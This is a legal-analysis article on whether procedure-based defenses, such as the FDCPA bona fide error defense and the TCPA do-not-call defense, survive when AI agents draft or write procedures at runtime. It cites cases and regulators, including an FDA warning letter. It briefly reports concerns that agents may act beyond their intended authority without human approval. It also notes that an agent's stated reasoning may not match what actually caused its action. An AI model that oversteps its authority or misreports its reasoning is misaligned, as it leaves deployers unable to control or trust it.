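# Legal defenses based on documented procedure when AI agents write the procedure

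## Why the law rewards documented procedure, and what agents change

A procedure-based defense is any legal rule that excuses an organization, or reduces what it owes, because it had proper procedures or followed them. A procedure is a stated series of steps for doing a task, meant to prevent error or wrongdoing, such as a hospital's checklist before surgery, a bank's steps for verifying a new customer, or a shop's rules for refunds. These defenses developed around documents that people wrote, signed, taught and filed. Many organizations now also use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. An agent can write procedures as well as follow them, and it sometimes writes one for a single task and never uses it again.

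### Where procedure earns protection

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec found rules of this kind across United States environmental, tort, employment, corporate, securities and health care law. For practical purposes, these rules fall into four groups: negligence, statutory defenses, criminal charging and sentencing, and regulatory safe harbors.

Negligence is the general area of law covering harm caused by carelessness. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level of caution the law requires in the circumstances) and so caused a loss. Following a sensible procedure is evidence of caution, but it isn't conclusive, because a court can find the procedure itself careless. A company that breaks its own rule gives the claimant an argument that it was careless.

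A statute can make procedure a defense to liability, for example by excusing a business whose error happened despite "reasonable procedures" to avoid it. Courts sometimes add a similar defense to a statute, as the US Supreme Court did for workplace harassment in 1998 in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. If a supervisor's harassment led to no dismissal, demotion or comparable action, the employer can escape liability by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available.

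A US company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job. Prosecutors therefore consider its compliance program when they decide whether to charge the company. The program consists of the policies, training, monitoring and discipline meant to prevent and detect violations. Federal sentencing guidelines allow a lower fine if the program was effective.

A safe harbor protects those who meet stated conditions from liability or enforcement. For example, a data-security law might shield any business that encrypts its customer records to a named standard. Safe harbors are attractive because a business can read the conditions beforehand and need not guess what a jury will later think reasonable.

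These rules differ in who has to prove what. The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the court on a point, and whoever has it loses the point if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. An affirmative defense is a set of facts, usually for the defendant to prove, that defeats or reduces liability even if everything the claimant alleges is true. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw from certain facts unless the other side disproves it. For example, a statute might presume that a company took reasonable care if it followed a recognized standard, unless the claimant proves otherwise.

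This matters most when records are incomplete. If nobody can establish which steps a company took on the day of an accident, the gap hurts the claimant first in a negligence case, because the claimant has to prove carelessness. Under an affirmative defense, the company can lose the case because of the same gap. A prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges applies no formal burden of this kind, but a company that asks for leniency still has to offer persuasive evidence.

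### Why courts and prosecutors look at procedure

Results depend partly on luck. A careful pharmacy can still make a rare, harmful error, and a careless one can go years without harming anybody. Judges, like other people, are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, according to research reviewed in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015). A procedure written before the event gives the court something to assess that the outcome did not shape. Similarly, under the 2001 federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which Krawiec quotes, failure to prevent an offense does not by itself mean that the program was ineffective.

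Intent is also hard to prove. An employer rarely announces that it dismissed someone because of race, so a judge has to infer the motive from circumstances, and an even-handed dismissal procedure looks like a sign of a lawful motive. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, traced how grievance procedures, evaluation systems and antiharassment policies became symbols of compliance with antidiscrimination law, first inside companies and then in court. They found that judges accepted such structures without scrutiny more often in cases about hidden motive than in harassment cases, even though the Supreme Court had expressly made the structures relevant in harassment cases.

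*Purpose-Driven Compliance* (Martinez, 2026) sets out a 1997 argument about incentives by the law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman. They argued that a company is better placed than the government to catch its own employees' misconduct, so the law should encourage it to look. Suppose that a bribe carries a $1 million fine whatever the company did to prevent it, and that a company must disclose any bribe it finds. If the government would catch one bribe in ten unaided, a company that never looks expects to pay $100,000 per bribe, while a company that looks and finds one pays the full million. Strict liability can therefore leave a company worse off for looking, but with no fine at all, it has little reason to look either. Arlen and Kraakman proposed keeping the full sanction for companies that do not police themselves and reducing it for those that do. On the figures above, the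 reduction has to be deep, or the policing has to prevent enough bribes to pay for itself.

### The objection that this breeds paperwork for show

The incentive argument depends on courts being able to tell a working program from an imitation. Krawiec argued in 2003 that they usually cannot, because the outward signs of an effective program are easy to mimic and its true effect is hard to judge, particularly after the event. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy a code of conduct and a training course, reduce its liability and carry on as before. Krawiec called this cosmetic compliance. Honest companies, meanwhile, must keep adding structures of doubtful value in case a court compares them with rivals whose programs are better documented. Krawiec did not think most managers were insincere, but objected to a legal test that sincere and insincere companies can pass in the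 same way.

Krieger and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and trained law students to record how each judge treated any of 45 kinds of organizational structure, from antidiscrimination policies to progressive discipline. They counted a judge as deferring when the judge took a structure as a sign of nondiscrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred, even after the researchers controlled for the type of claim, the stage of the case, the judge's politics and the plaintiff's characteristics. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor plaintiffs.

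Their examples include *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a 2000 decision by a New York federal court. The employer's harassment policy required the plaintiff to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and did not guarantee protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do."

This kind of regression cannot rule out that some judges had already decided to rule for the employer and cited the policy as an extra reason. The sample is also old. But the *Leopold* example does not depend on statistics, because the policy existed and could not have done its job. Some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs with concrete goals that the company was accountable for raised the numbers of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking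 programs did little.

Bribery enforcement gives the critics weaker support. Martinez lists the largest foreign-bribery penalty that a company agreed to pay the US Department of Justice in each year from 2014 to 2024. Ten of the eleven exceed $200 million, although large companies had invested heavily in antibribery programs long before then. The figures don't show how many bribes those programs stopped.

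Enforcement agencies answer the critics by saying that they now ask whether a program works. Under the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that applies this approach to AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence." *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports the department's view that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a program is effective, though a program may earn credit even if it fails to prevent misconduct. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026),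 prosecutors will also consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed and decided and what the system did.

This is a real change from *Leopold*, but it only partly answers Krawiec. The sentencing guidelines already required a program to be "effective" when Krawiec wrote, and the criticism was that outsiders could not verify that it was. Requiring effectiveness helps only as far as the company can produce evidence of it. Agents make this problem more pressing because they can write a polished manual in minutes, which makes having one a weaker sign of care.

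### Six facts that a written procedure helps to prove

It is useful, then, to separate what a conventional written procedure actually helps to prove:

1. Prior existence: the procedure existed before the event.
2. Adoption: someone with authority adopted it.
3. Content: its steps were reasonable for the risk.
4. Knowledge: the staff who had to apply it knew it.
5. Adherence: they followed it on the occasion in question.
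6. Checking: someone examined, over time, whether staff followed it and whether it worked.

A company can prove some of these and fail on others. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), which Krieger and colleagues give as an example of proper scrutiny, an employer defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its policy against nepotism, since her husband also worked there. The policy was real, but the court noted that the company had not applied it to many male applicants whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to the plaintiff until after she complained. Her promotion would not have broken the policy's exact terms either. The company lost because the policy's prior existence was not enough without knowledge and adherence.

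A binder of written procedures can support most of the list at modest cost. The cover has a date and a signature, the training register records who learned the rules, and the case file and audit report cover the rest. The cost is low because the text doesn't change. Once the company has shown that the steps were reasonable, that showing applies to every transaction under the same version, and a reviewer can compare thousands of decisions with one page of rules.

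### What changes when an agent is the author

Agents disrupt that arrangement. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes agents as able to plan and act "without predefined rules or logic programming." Ruppert warns that they may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. How much this weakens a defense depends on what the agent wrote and when. An agent may draft a procedure that people then adopt, keep revising a standing procedure, or write a runtime procedure, which it produces during the task and often for that task alone.

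Suppose a law requires sellers to refund faulty goods however late the buyer complains, but excuses a seller who wrongly refuses despite having reasonable procedures. A retailer's head of customer service wrote and signed a two-page refund manual in January. It requires clerks to ask whether the item is faulty and to send any claim of a fault to a supervisor before refusing. In March a buyer brings back a heater after 40 days and says that it smells of burning. The clerk sends the claim to a supervisor, who misjudges it and refuses the refund. The manual, the training register, the case file and a monthly review of 100 refusals give the retailer evidence on all six facts.

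Suppose first that an agent drafted the manual and the head of customer service only signed it. The retailer can prove prior existence, knowledge, adherence and checking as easily as before, because the same clerks learn and apply a fixed text. Its evidence on adoption and content is weaker. The signature may show approval by someone who never read past the first page. And if opposing counsel asks why the manual sends faults to a supervisor but lets clerks refuse everything else, the agent that wrote it cannot testify. The agent's stated reasoning, the explanation it gives for its action, may not match what caused it to write the rule. Ruppert also notes that agents lack tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding of an experienced employee, so a fluent draft can omit something that everyone in the shop knows. A human reviewer can fix both weaknesses by testing the draft against the law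 and the business and recording the reasons for keeping or changing each step. The retailer then relies on the reviewer's judgment, much as it would if a junior employee or an outside consultant had written the draft.

The defense is harder to make if the retailer lets the agent revise the manual whenever patterns of fraud change. Suppose that by the time the buyer returns the heater, the agent has issued fifteen versions, one of which dropped the referral to a supervisor for claims more than 30 days after purchase. The retailer can easily show that it had a refund procedure, but it must also show which version was in force at the moment it refused the refund, and that the agent did not make the relevant edit after the buyer complained. Adoption is weaker because the head of customer service signed the January text and perhaps nothing since. Staff may know only the version they were trained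 on, so a clerk who follows the January rules may be breaking the current ones. The content can also drift through edits that each look harmless. Reviews are also less effective, because if the 100 refusals in a review are spread evenly over fifteen versions, the reviewer sees only six or seven decisions under each, too few to reveal anything but a gross defect.

When an agent writes the procedure at runtime, there is no manual to date or sign. The agent receives the buyer's message and writes a plan: find the order, compare the purchase date with the 30-day return window, look up the buyer's history, and refuse if the window has closed. It carries out the plan in under a minute and discards it. The plan existed for only a few seconds before the refusal, and the retailer needs a record made at the time to prove that the plan came first and wasn't written afterwards as an explanation. Nobody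 adopted the plan. No clerk knew it, and asking whether the agent knew it adds little, since the agent had just written it. The plan also has no history of use, so the retailer has to defend its content on the merits, and here it didn't include checking whether the heater was faulty, which was the one question the law made important.

When an agent writes the procedure, adherence may become easier to prove, because a log can show each step in more detail than any clerk's notes, but it is weaker evidence of care. A clerk who follows a manual submits to a limit that someone else set beforehand. An agent that follows its own plan keeps to a limit that it chose moments earlier and, unless something prevents it, could have rewritten halfway through. If the plan was careless, following it perfectly is no evidence of care. Reviewers also have to check something different, because a procedure that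 ran once can't be audited over time. They can instead sample many such plans and measure how often the agent writes one that leaves out the question about faults.

However, a plan that an agent writes for one buyer can account for facts that a two-page manual ignores, such as a smell of burning, and a court that cares about substance may prefer a well-fitted plan to a rigid rule. The retailer can also restore much of what it lost by setting some rules that apply to every task. It might adopt a human-approved template of limits and required steps within which the agent may write its own procedures. The template could include the rule that only a supervisor may refuse a buyer who reports a fault. It would have a date, a signature and a stable text, and the retailer could test whether the agent follows it. Whether the template counts as the "procedure" that the law requires depends on the wording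 of the particular defense.

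## Reading what a particular statutory defense requires

To judge whether a defense covers an agent-written procedure, a lawyer can start by splitting the statute's wording into separate conditions. These conditions determine who has the burden of proof, whether the organization needs a fixed procedure or only reasonable care, who must know about the procedure, and which mistakes the defense excuses. A procedure that satisfies one defense may not satisfy another. US debt-collection law is a good example because its defense is one sentence long and judges have examined almost every word.

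### The debt collector's "bona fide error" defense

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) of 1977 restricts how professional debt collectors treat the people they pursue. A collector that breaks it, even by accident, is usually liable and may owe the person's actual losses, up to $1,000 more, and legal fees. Section 1692k(c) of title 15 of the US Code makes an exception for a collector that "shows by a preponderance of evidence that the violation was not intentional". The collector must also show that the violation "resulted from a bona fide error" despite "the maintenance of procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error".

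The word "shows" puts the burden of proof on the collector, and "a preponderance of evidence" means more likely than not. To use the defense, the collector has to prove all three elements: that it did not intend the violation, that the cause was a genuine mistake, and that it maintained suitable procedures.

Many collectors fail to prove that they had adequate procedures. In 2002 a landlord's file showed that a former tenant, Robert Reichert, owed $1,899.20. The landlord then added $225, marked as a lawyer's fee for writing a letter, although the lease allowed such fees only in litigation. The collector demanded the full amount. Its evidence of procedures was a manager's statement that the landlord had never sent wrong information before and that the company had "extensive procedures". In *Reichert v. National Credit Systems* (2008), Judge Schroeder, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal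 appeals court for the western states, held that this was not enough. A collector has to explain what its procedures were and how they would have prevented the mistake. Schroeder also quoted a two-step test from an earlier case: whether the collector "actually employed or implemented" the procedures, and whether they fitted the specific error. By the same reasoning, a manager's sworn statement that "our agent verifies every account" would not be enough on its own.

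### *Jerman*: what a procedure is, and which mistakes it can excuse

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer & Ulrich* (2010). In April 2006 the Carlisle law firm filed a foreclosure suit against Karen Jerman for a mortgage company. Its papers included a notice that the firm would assume the debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. Her lawyer disputed the debt, the mortgage company admitted that she had already paid, and the firm withdrew the suit. Jerman then sued the firm, arguing that the FDCPA lets people dispute a debt without doing so in writing. The trial judge sided with her but excused the firm because it had made an honest mistake about a question on which courts were divided, and an appeals court agreed.

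The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, holding that the defense does not cover violations caused by a collector's misreading of the FDCPA itself. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, relied partly on the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. She also noted that Congress had separately protected collectors who follow an official advisory opinion, and that this protection would have little purpose if an honest private opinion worked just as well.

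The opinion's third argument was about the word "procedures". Sotomayor quoted a dictionary definition, "a series of steps followed in a regular orderly definite way", and concluded that Congress had mainly clerical and factual mistakes in mind. Her examples of procedures were internal controls that stop employees from contacting people at the wrong time of day or misstating what they owe. Legal reasoning, by contrast, she wrote, "is not a mechanical or strictly linear process".

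Justice Kennedy, dissenting, replied that the firm did have procedures against legal errors. It had put one lawyer in charge of FDCPA compliance, sent that lawyer to seminars, circulated important cases, trained new lawyers and held regular meetings. Kennedy pointed out that the statute requires reasonable safeguards, not safeguards that eliminate most errors. The majority accepted that some organizations keep such procedures but still held that the defense did not cover legal errors.

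Under *Jerman*, an agent-written procedure therefore supports the defense only if its steps are regular and orderly and the mistake they failed to prevent was not a misreading of the FDCPA.

### Whether a plan used once can be a "procedure"

Suppose an agent writes a five-step plan for checking one debtor's account, follows it and never uses it again. The steps are orderly, but whether they are "regular" depends on whether that word means methodical or recurring. Sotomayor's examples are standing controls, which suggests recurring, but the Court did not need to decide the point. Even a plan used once might satisfy the word "maintenance". If maintaining a procedure means actually using it, a collector can argue that it maintained the plan during the check.

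A collector could also argue that its regular procedure was a rule that the agent must always write a plan before contacting anyone. *Leeb v. Nationwide Credit Corporation* makes this argument hard. The collector in that case sent Gregory Leeb a form letter demanding payment of a disputed $327 medical bill, then argued that company policy forbade sending that letter in response to a dispute. Judge Williams (2015) held for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, that a policy "allegedly barring some action but saying nothing about what action to take" was not a procedure. An instruction to "write a sensible plan" has a similar defect, because it gives no step aimed at any particular error.

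The best precedent for a debt collector that uses an AI agent is a case about simple, partly automated checks. Mehdi Abdollahzadeh made his last successful payment on a credit card in August 2010, and Illinois allowed five years to sue. A June 2011 payment bounced, but the debt buyer's records listed it as the last payment. The Mandarich law firm relied on those records and demanded payment in December 2015, then sued two months later, both after the five years had ended. The debt buyer's parent company ran software every night to remove debts that were too old, and a Mandarich lawyer checked the dates on each account. The firm had no written definition of "last payment", but in practice it used the last payment that cleared.

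In *Abdollahzadeh v. Mandarich Law Group* (2019), Judge Sykes upheld the defense for the Seventh Circuit. Sykes read *Jerman* to require steps that are orderly and regular, but not necessarily numerous, complex, or state of the art. The defense succeeded even though the firm had overlooked a clue in its own papers, which showed the same balance before and after the supposed payment.

Automation and the lack of a manual therefore do not rule out the defense. But every check in *Abdollahzadeh* recurred, with the software running each night and the lawyers looking at the same dates on every account. A collector that relies only on a plan written for one debtor is asking a court to go further than that case did, and must defend the content of each plan separately.

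### Procedures on paper, and procedures left to somebody else

Collectors also lose because they can't prove that a real document was in use. In *Abdul Crawford v. North American Credit Services, Inc* (Eleventh Circuit, 2025), a collector sent a hospital courier two letters demanding payment for treatment of a work injury, which workers' compensation covered. The collector offered the court a document called "insurance work instructions", but the judges refused to treat it as evidence because nobody had authenticated it or testified that the company used it. The instructions would have failed anyway because they dealt with helping patients make insurance claims, which might correct a wrong demand but would not stop the company from sending one. In *Hammock v Landmark* (2020), a collector asserted that its policies strictly followed a trade association's guidelines, but the district court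 found that the evidence did not support this.

In *Rabuck v. Pollack & Rosen, P.A.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a law firm's defense failed because of the date on its evidence. The firm sued Sarah Rabuck in the wrong county in July 2024. Its policy required lawyers to determine the correct county before suing, and it produced the results of an address search, but the printout was dated December 30, 2024, five months after the suit. A collector that relies on an agent's verification plan would also face the question of when the plan was written.

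A debt collector can't meet the defense's requirements just by making someone else responsible for accuracy. In *Urbina v. National Business Factors* (2020), a collector had required its client by contract to supply accurate information, and the Ninth Circuit called this an "attempt to outsource the duties the FDCPA imposes upon debt collectors". A contract in which an AI vendor promises a compliant agent looks much the same. Courts differ on how much a collector may rely on others. Sykes allowed the Mandarich firm to trust its client's records without independent verification, but the client had sworn that they were correct and the firm also had its own check.

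### When the agent gets the law wrong

If an agent drafts a letter telling a consumer to dispute the debt in writing, and that instruction misstates the FDCPA, *Jerman* bars the defense no matter how many cases the agent read first. The majority feared that collectors without legal training could win blanket immunity by asking a lawyer, and immunity would be even easier to get if asking an agent counted.

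An agent applying the law to an account can also make a legal mistake that looks factual. In *Wood v. Security Credit Services*, a 2025 Seventh Circuit case summarized by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), a debt buyer failed to report a debt as disputed. The consumer had disputed the debt but said nothing after the original lender verified it, and the buyer took the silence to mean that the dispute was over. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the buyer should have known better. If so, the court said, the mistake was one of law and the defense was unavailable. An agent that sorts accounts into "disputed" and "not disputed" makes this kind of judgment constantly.

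*Jerman* left open whether the defense covers mistakes about other laws, including state law, a question on which appeals courts had divided. The Tenth Circuit had allowed the defense for a misreading of a Utah statute on bad checks, while the Eighth had refused it for a mistake about Minnesota garnishment law. In *Abdollahzadeh*, the firm used the wrong payment date because it did not know that the June 2011 payment had bounced, which was a mistake of fact. If an agent had known that the payment bounced but wrongly concluded that it still restarted the five-year clock, the mistake would have been one of state law.

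A collector might cite the Truth in Lending Act to argue that an agent's false legal statement is a computer malfunction, not a misinterpretation. Congress copied the FDCPA's wording from that act, and in 1980 it added examples of excusable errors to the act, including calculation mistakes, computer malfunctions and programming mistakes. But the same amendment excluded errors of legal judgment, and Congress never added the list to the FDCPA.

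The argument that an error was clerical is stronger if a person had already decided what the law requires. Suppose an approved letter gives the consumer 30 days to dispute the debt, and the agent copies this as 3 days. Nobody misread the statute, so the error looks clerical. If the collector instead left the agent to work out the deadline, and it chose 3 days, the error looks like a legal judgment delegated to software. Courts may be unsympathetic even to a clerical error. insideARM's *The Good and the Bad*, a trade-press commentary, criticizes the court in *Garcia* for assuming that experienced programmers do not make typographical errors in collection letters.

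A collector can protect itself on an unsettled legal point by following an official advisory opinion in good faith, but it can't get these opinions as fast as an agent works. When the Supreme Court decided *Jerman*, the Federal Trade Commission had issued only four in ten years, usually taking three or four months for each. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later took over this role, and according to NCLC it withdrew three FDCPA opinions in May 2025. Official advice can still help a collector settle the wording of a standing letter.

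### The do-not-call defense

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) lets people sue over repeated telephone solicitations to numbers on the national do-not-call list. A person can claim up to $500 per violation, or three times that if the violation was deliberate. Under section 227(c)(5) of title 47, a seller has an affirmative defense if it proves that it has "established and implemented, with due care, reasonable practices and procedures" to prevent such calls.

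A regulation of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spells out what this means. The call must have been an error, and the seller's routine business practice must include all of the following:

1. written procedures for complying with the do-not-call rules;
2. training of personnel in those procedures;
3. a list of numbers that the seller may not contact;
4. a process for preventing solicitations to numbers on the do-not-call lists;
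5. a process to ensure that the seller uses the national list only for compliance.

An agent's plan for one marketing campaign can't meet these conditions, because it is not routine and nobody has trained staff in it. Software can, however, do much of what the conditions require. In *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, David Van Elzen sued over four text messages about home warranties. The company said he had requested them through its website, which he denied. Judge Griesbach found that only a trial could settle who was telling the truth about consent, but ended the case in April 2026 because the company had met the conditions of the defense. It had a written policy, a training manual and its own do-not-call list, and its software blocked calls to numbers on that list. It had also bought access to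 the national do-not-call list, and it contacted only people it believed had consented.

*Van Elzen* involved ordinary call-management software, not an agent that wrote its own procedures, though Griesbach quoted a law review article on the very large damages that courts face when "machines and artificial intelligence" commit many small violations. For a deployer, the useful part of the decision is the combination of written rules, trained people and a technical block that worked the same way every time.

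The court in Griesbach also rejected the FCC's view that consent must be in writing, because the statute does not require writing and courts no longer have to accept the agency's reading of it. A seller might similarly argue that "reasonable practices and procedures" need not be written. Relying on this argument is risky, since the court applied the FCC's five conditions to the defense without questioning them.

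### Accuracy, supervision, harassment and workplace safety

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that compile credit reports to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" (15 U.S.C. § 1681e(b)). This is a duty, not an exception to liability, so the consumer generally has to prove that the company breached it. Some courts instead require the company to prove that its procedures were reasonable once the consumer has shown that the report was wrong.

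These words leave more room for a runtime procedure than the do-not-call rule does. They do not mention writing or training, and a plan fitted to an unusual file could be more accurate than a fixed routine. But the plan has to examine whatever is in doubt. Two cases illustrate this for a neighboring duty, which applies to businesses that supply data to credit reporting companies. NCLC's *Eleventh Circuit Issues Must Read FCRA Decision* reports that the judges in *Marchisio v. Carrington Mortgage Services* (2019) held that merely checking whether the data conformed was an unreasonable way to investigate a disputed debt. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a collector confirmed a disputed phone bill by checking the customer's name and the amount with AT&T, but never asked whether she had a contract or had received any service. The judge rejected most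 of the collector's arguments for ending the credit-reporting claim without a trial. An agent makes the same mistake if it compares two copies of the same wrong record.

Under section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the Securities and Exchange Commission can discipline a brokerage firm that "failed reasonably to supervise" someone who broke the law. The firm has a defense if it had "established procedures, and a system for applying such procedures", that it could reasonably expect to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. It must also have carried out its duties under that system, without reasonable cause to think that people were ignoring it. The Commission must prove the failure to supervise, but in practice the firm must produce the evidence that it qualifies for the defense.

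"Established" suggests that the procedures must exist before the supervisor applies them, and the separate mention of "a system" means that well-written procedures are not enough. A plan that an agent writes while reviewing one trade would have difficulty meeting either requirement. The defense also concerns supervision of another "person", which the Act defines as an individual, a company or a government body. If a broker uses an agent to mislead a client, the firm can invoke the defense for its supervision of the broker. If an agent sends the misleading message with no broker involved, the Commission could try to charge the firm directly with the violation, and the supervision defense might not apply.

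The harassment defense from *Faragher* and *Ellerth* requires the employer to prove both that it took reasonable care "to prevent and correct promptly any sexually harassing behavior" and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. The Supreme Court did not require a written policy in every case. But an employee is hardly unreasonable for not using a complaint procedure that nobody announced, so a procedure that an agent writes at runtime cannot serve as the complaint procedure. The employer has a stronger argument for relying on a runtime procedure after someone complains. An agent might draw up a plan for that investigation, listing the witnesses and messages to examine, and the employer could offer the plan as evidence of prompt correction.

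The workplace-safety defense is the hardest to support with procedures written at runtime. Federal safety regulators can cite an employer for a dangerous condition that a worker caused. The employer can respond by arguing unpreventable employee misconduct, a defense that comes from case law. To succeed, the employer has to show that it had work rules designed to prevent the violation, communicated them to employees, looked for violations and enforced the rules when it found any. Most courts put the burden of proof on the employer.

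If an agent omits safety harnesses from a roofing crew's work plan and the crew follows the plan, no employee has disobeyed, so the employer has no misconduct to blame. If the employer has a standing rule on harnesses, the plan further weakens the employer's defense, because it contradicts the rule and suggests that the employer does not enforce it.

The do-not-call, broker supervision and workplace-safety defenses need a standing rule that people know and apply, while the credit-reporting duty requires only reasonable precautions. The debt-collection and harassment defenses fall in between. A debt collector's steps must be regular but may be unwritten. An employer facing a harassment claim needs a known route for complaints but has more freedom in how it investigates them.

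| Defense or duty | Key words or conditions | Who usually has to prove it | Could a single-use plan be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error" | Collector | Doubtful |
| Do-not-call | "reasonable practices and procedures", written and taught under the FCC rule | Seller | No |
| Credit reporting | "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" | Consumer, though courts differ | Possibly |
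| Broker supervision | "established procedures, and a system for applying such procedures" | Firm, for the exception | Very unlikely |
| Workplace harassment | Reasonable care, and an employee who unreasonably failed to use the help offered | Employer | Only for investigating a complaint |
| Workplace safety | Work rules, communicated, monitored and enforced | Employer, in most courts | No |

### Whether an approved template counts as the standing procedure

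Since single-use plans are so weak under most of these defenses, much depends on the human-approved template within which an agent writes them.

A deployer has a good argument that the template is the procedure. It exists before the event, it applies to every task, and its required steps are the same each time. Human procedures also leave room for judgment. The Mandarich firm's lawyers had to examine each account and decide whether the debt was too old. Schroeder's opinion in *Reichert* approvingly described another collector's eight-step review before each lawsuit, which must also have required judgment. Nobody concluded that the need for judgment disqualified these as procedures. On this view, an agent that chooses which database to search first is filling in a detail, much as an employee would.

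A claimant can answer that some templates leave most of the procedure unspecified. "Do not contact the wrong person" sets a limit but, like the policy in *Leeb*, gives no steps for obeying it. A template that leaves the important check to the agent may also fail the requirement that procedures fit the specific error. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because an employee who works under a manual has usually been trained in it and can tell the court how the firm understood it. An agent may interpret the same words differently on two similar accounts, and *Jerman* contrasted mechanical steps with that kind of reasoning.

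Either argument can succeed, depending on what the template contains. A practical way to judge a template is to cross out everything the agent wrote and ask whether the remaining steps could reasonably have been expected to stop the error. If they could, the deployer is relying on a standing procedure with flexible parts. If the only step that might have caught the error was one the agent chose to add or omit, the deployer is relying on a runtime procedure.

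These defenses also depend on who is trained or informed. Under the do-not-call rule, loading a template into an agent's instructions is not training personnel, so the seller should also train the employees who configure and supervise the agent. For workplace safety, an employer that gives a template only to the agent has not communicated anything to the crew.

### A worked example: the wrong James Carter

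A collection agency uses an agent to handle 20,000 overdue hospital bills. For each account, the agent reads the hospital's file, writes a plan for confirming the debtor's identity, follows the plan and sends a text message. One file concerns James Carter, who owes $840 and has changed phone numbers. The agent plans to search a commercial database for a James Carter in the same city, take the most recent number and text a demand for payment. The text reaches a different James Carter, who owes nothing and sues under the FDCPA. The agency accepts that the message broke the law and relies on the bona fide error defense.

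The agency can probably prove that the violation was unintentional. The agent's log shows that it took the number to be the debtor's, and nobody at the agency knew otherwise. Sykes's opinion helps because it requires the collector to show that it did not intend the violation, even if it intended the act. The agency's position would worsen if Carter replied "wrong person" and the agent kept texting.

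The mistake also looks genuine and factual, since it concerned who owned a phone number. It would have been a mistake of law if the agent had found Carter's brother and decided that the FDCPA allowed it to demand payment from relatives. A case that starts with bad contact details can end up involving a mistake of law. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Indiana appellate court reverses summary judgment in FDCPA case* (2023) describes a collector that mailed medical bills to an address where the debtor no longer lived, and later failed to stop communicating about the disputed debt. The court rejected the defense because the relevant mistake was one of law.

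The agency will struggle to meet the procedures requirement. It can prove from its log that the plan existed before the text and that the agent followed it. But even if a judge accepts that a plan used once can be a procedure, this one was not suited to preventing the error. The obvious risk was that two people in one city share a name, and matching name and city cannot tell them apart. Showing that the agent also checked dates of birth on many other accounts would hurt the agency more than help it, because it would prove that the agency had a workable check and did not ensure that the agent used it. Adding the check after Carter complains won't make the defense succeed either.

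Now suppose the agency had adopted a template a year earlier. Under the template, the agent must match the person's full name, date of birth and one previous address to the hospital's file before sending any message. Software blocks the message unless all three match, and the agent refers doubtful accounts to an employee. The agent may still choose which databases to search and in what order. The wrong Carter receives a text anyway, because the hospital had mistakenly put his date of birth and previous address in the debtor's file.

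This defense is much stronger. The agency can explain each step, show that the step applied to every account and say exactly how it was meant to prevent mistaken identity. In the Seventh Circuit, the agency could cite Sykes on relying on a client's consistent records. It could also cite *Ross v Fin Asset Mgmt Sys* (2023), in which Judge Kirsch upheld the defense for a collector that had phoned a woman in connection with her husband's debt. In the Ninth or Eleventh Circuit, Carter's lawyer would argue that a collector must catch discoverable errors itself. The lawyer would then search the hospital's file for a clue the agency should have noticed, such as two different middle initials.

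If the template existed but no software enforced it, the result would depend on how the agent usually behaved. If the agent skipped the date of birth on a single account, that could be the kind of error the defense excuses. If the logs showed that it had skipped that step on 3,000 of the 20,000 accounts, the agency would struggle to prove that it had maintained the procedure at all.

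## Deciding who approves a procedure that an agent writes

Any text that a company intends to rely on, including a template, needs an approver. Drug manufacturing is a useful place to start because its rules on approving written procedures are unusually exact, and a regulator has already applied them to documents that AI agents wrote.

### The Purolea warning letter

On April 2, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators had inspected the plant the previous October. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner told them that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the standing instructions for making and checking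 a product.

The company had not checked that these documents were accurate and lawful. FDA treated this as a violation of section 211.22(c) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which means showing beforehand that a manufacturing process reliably yields the intended product. FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100 for that requirement. The owner replied that the company had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

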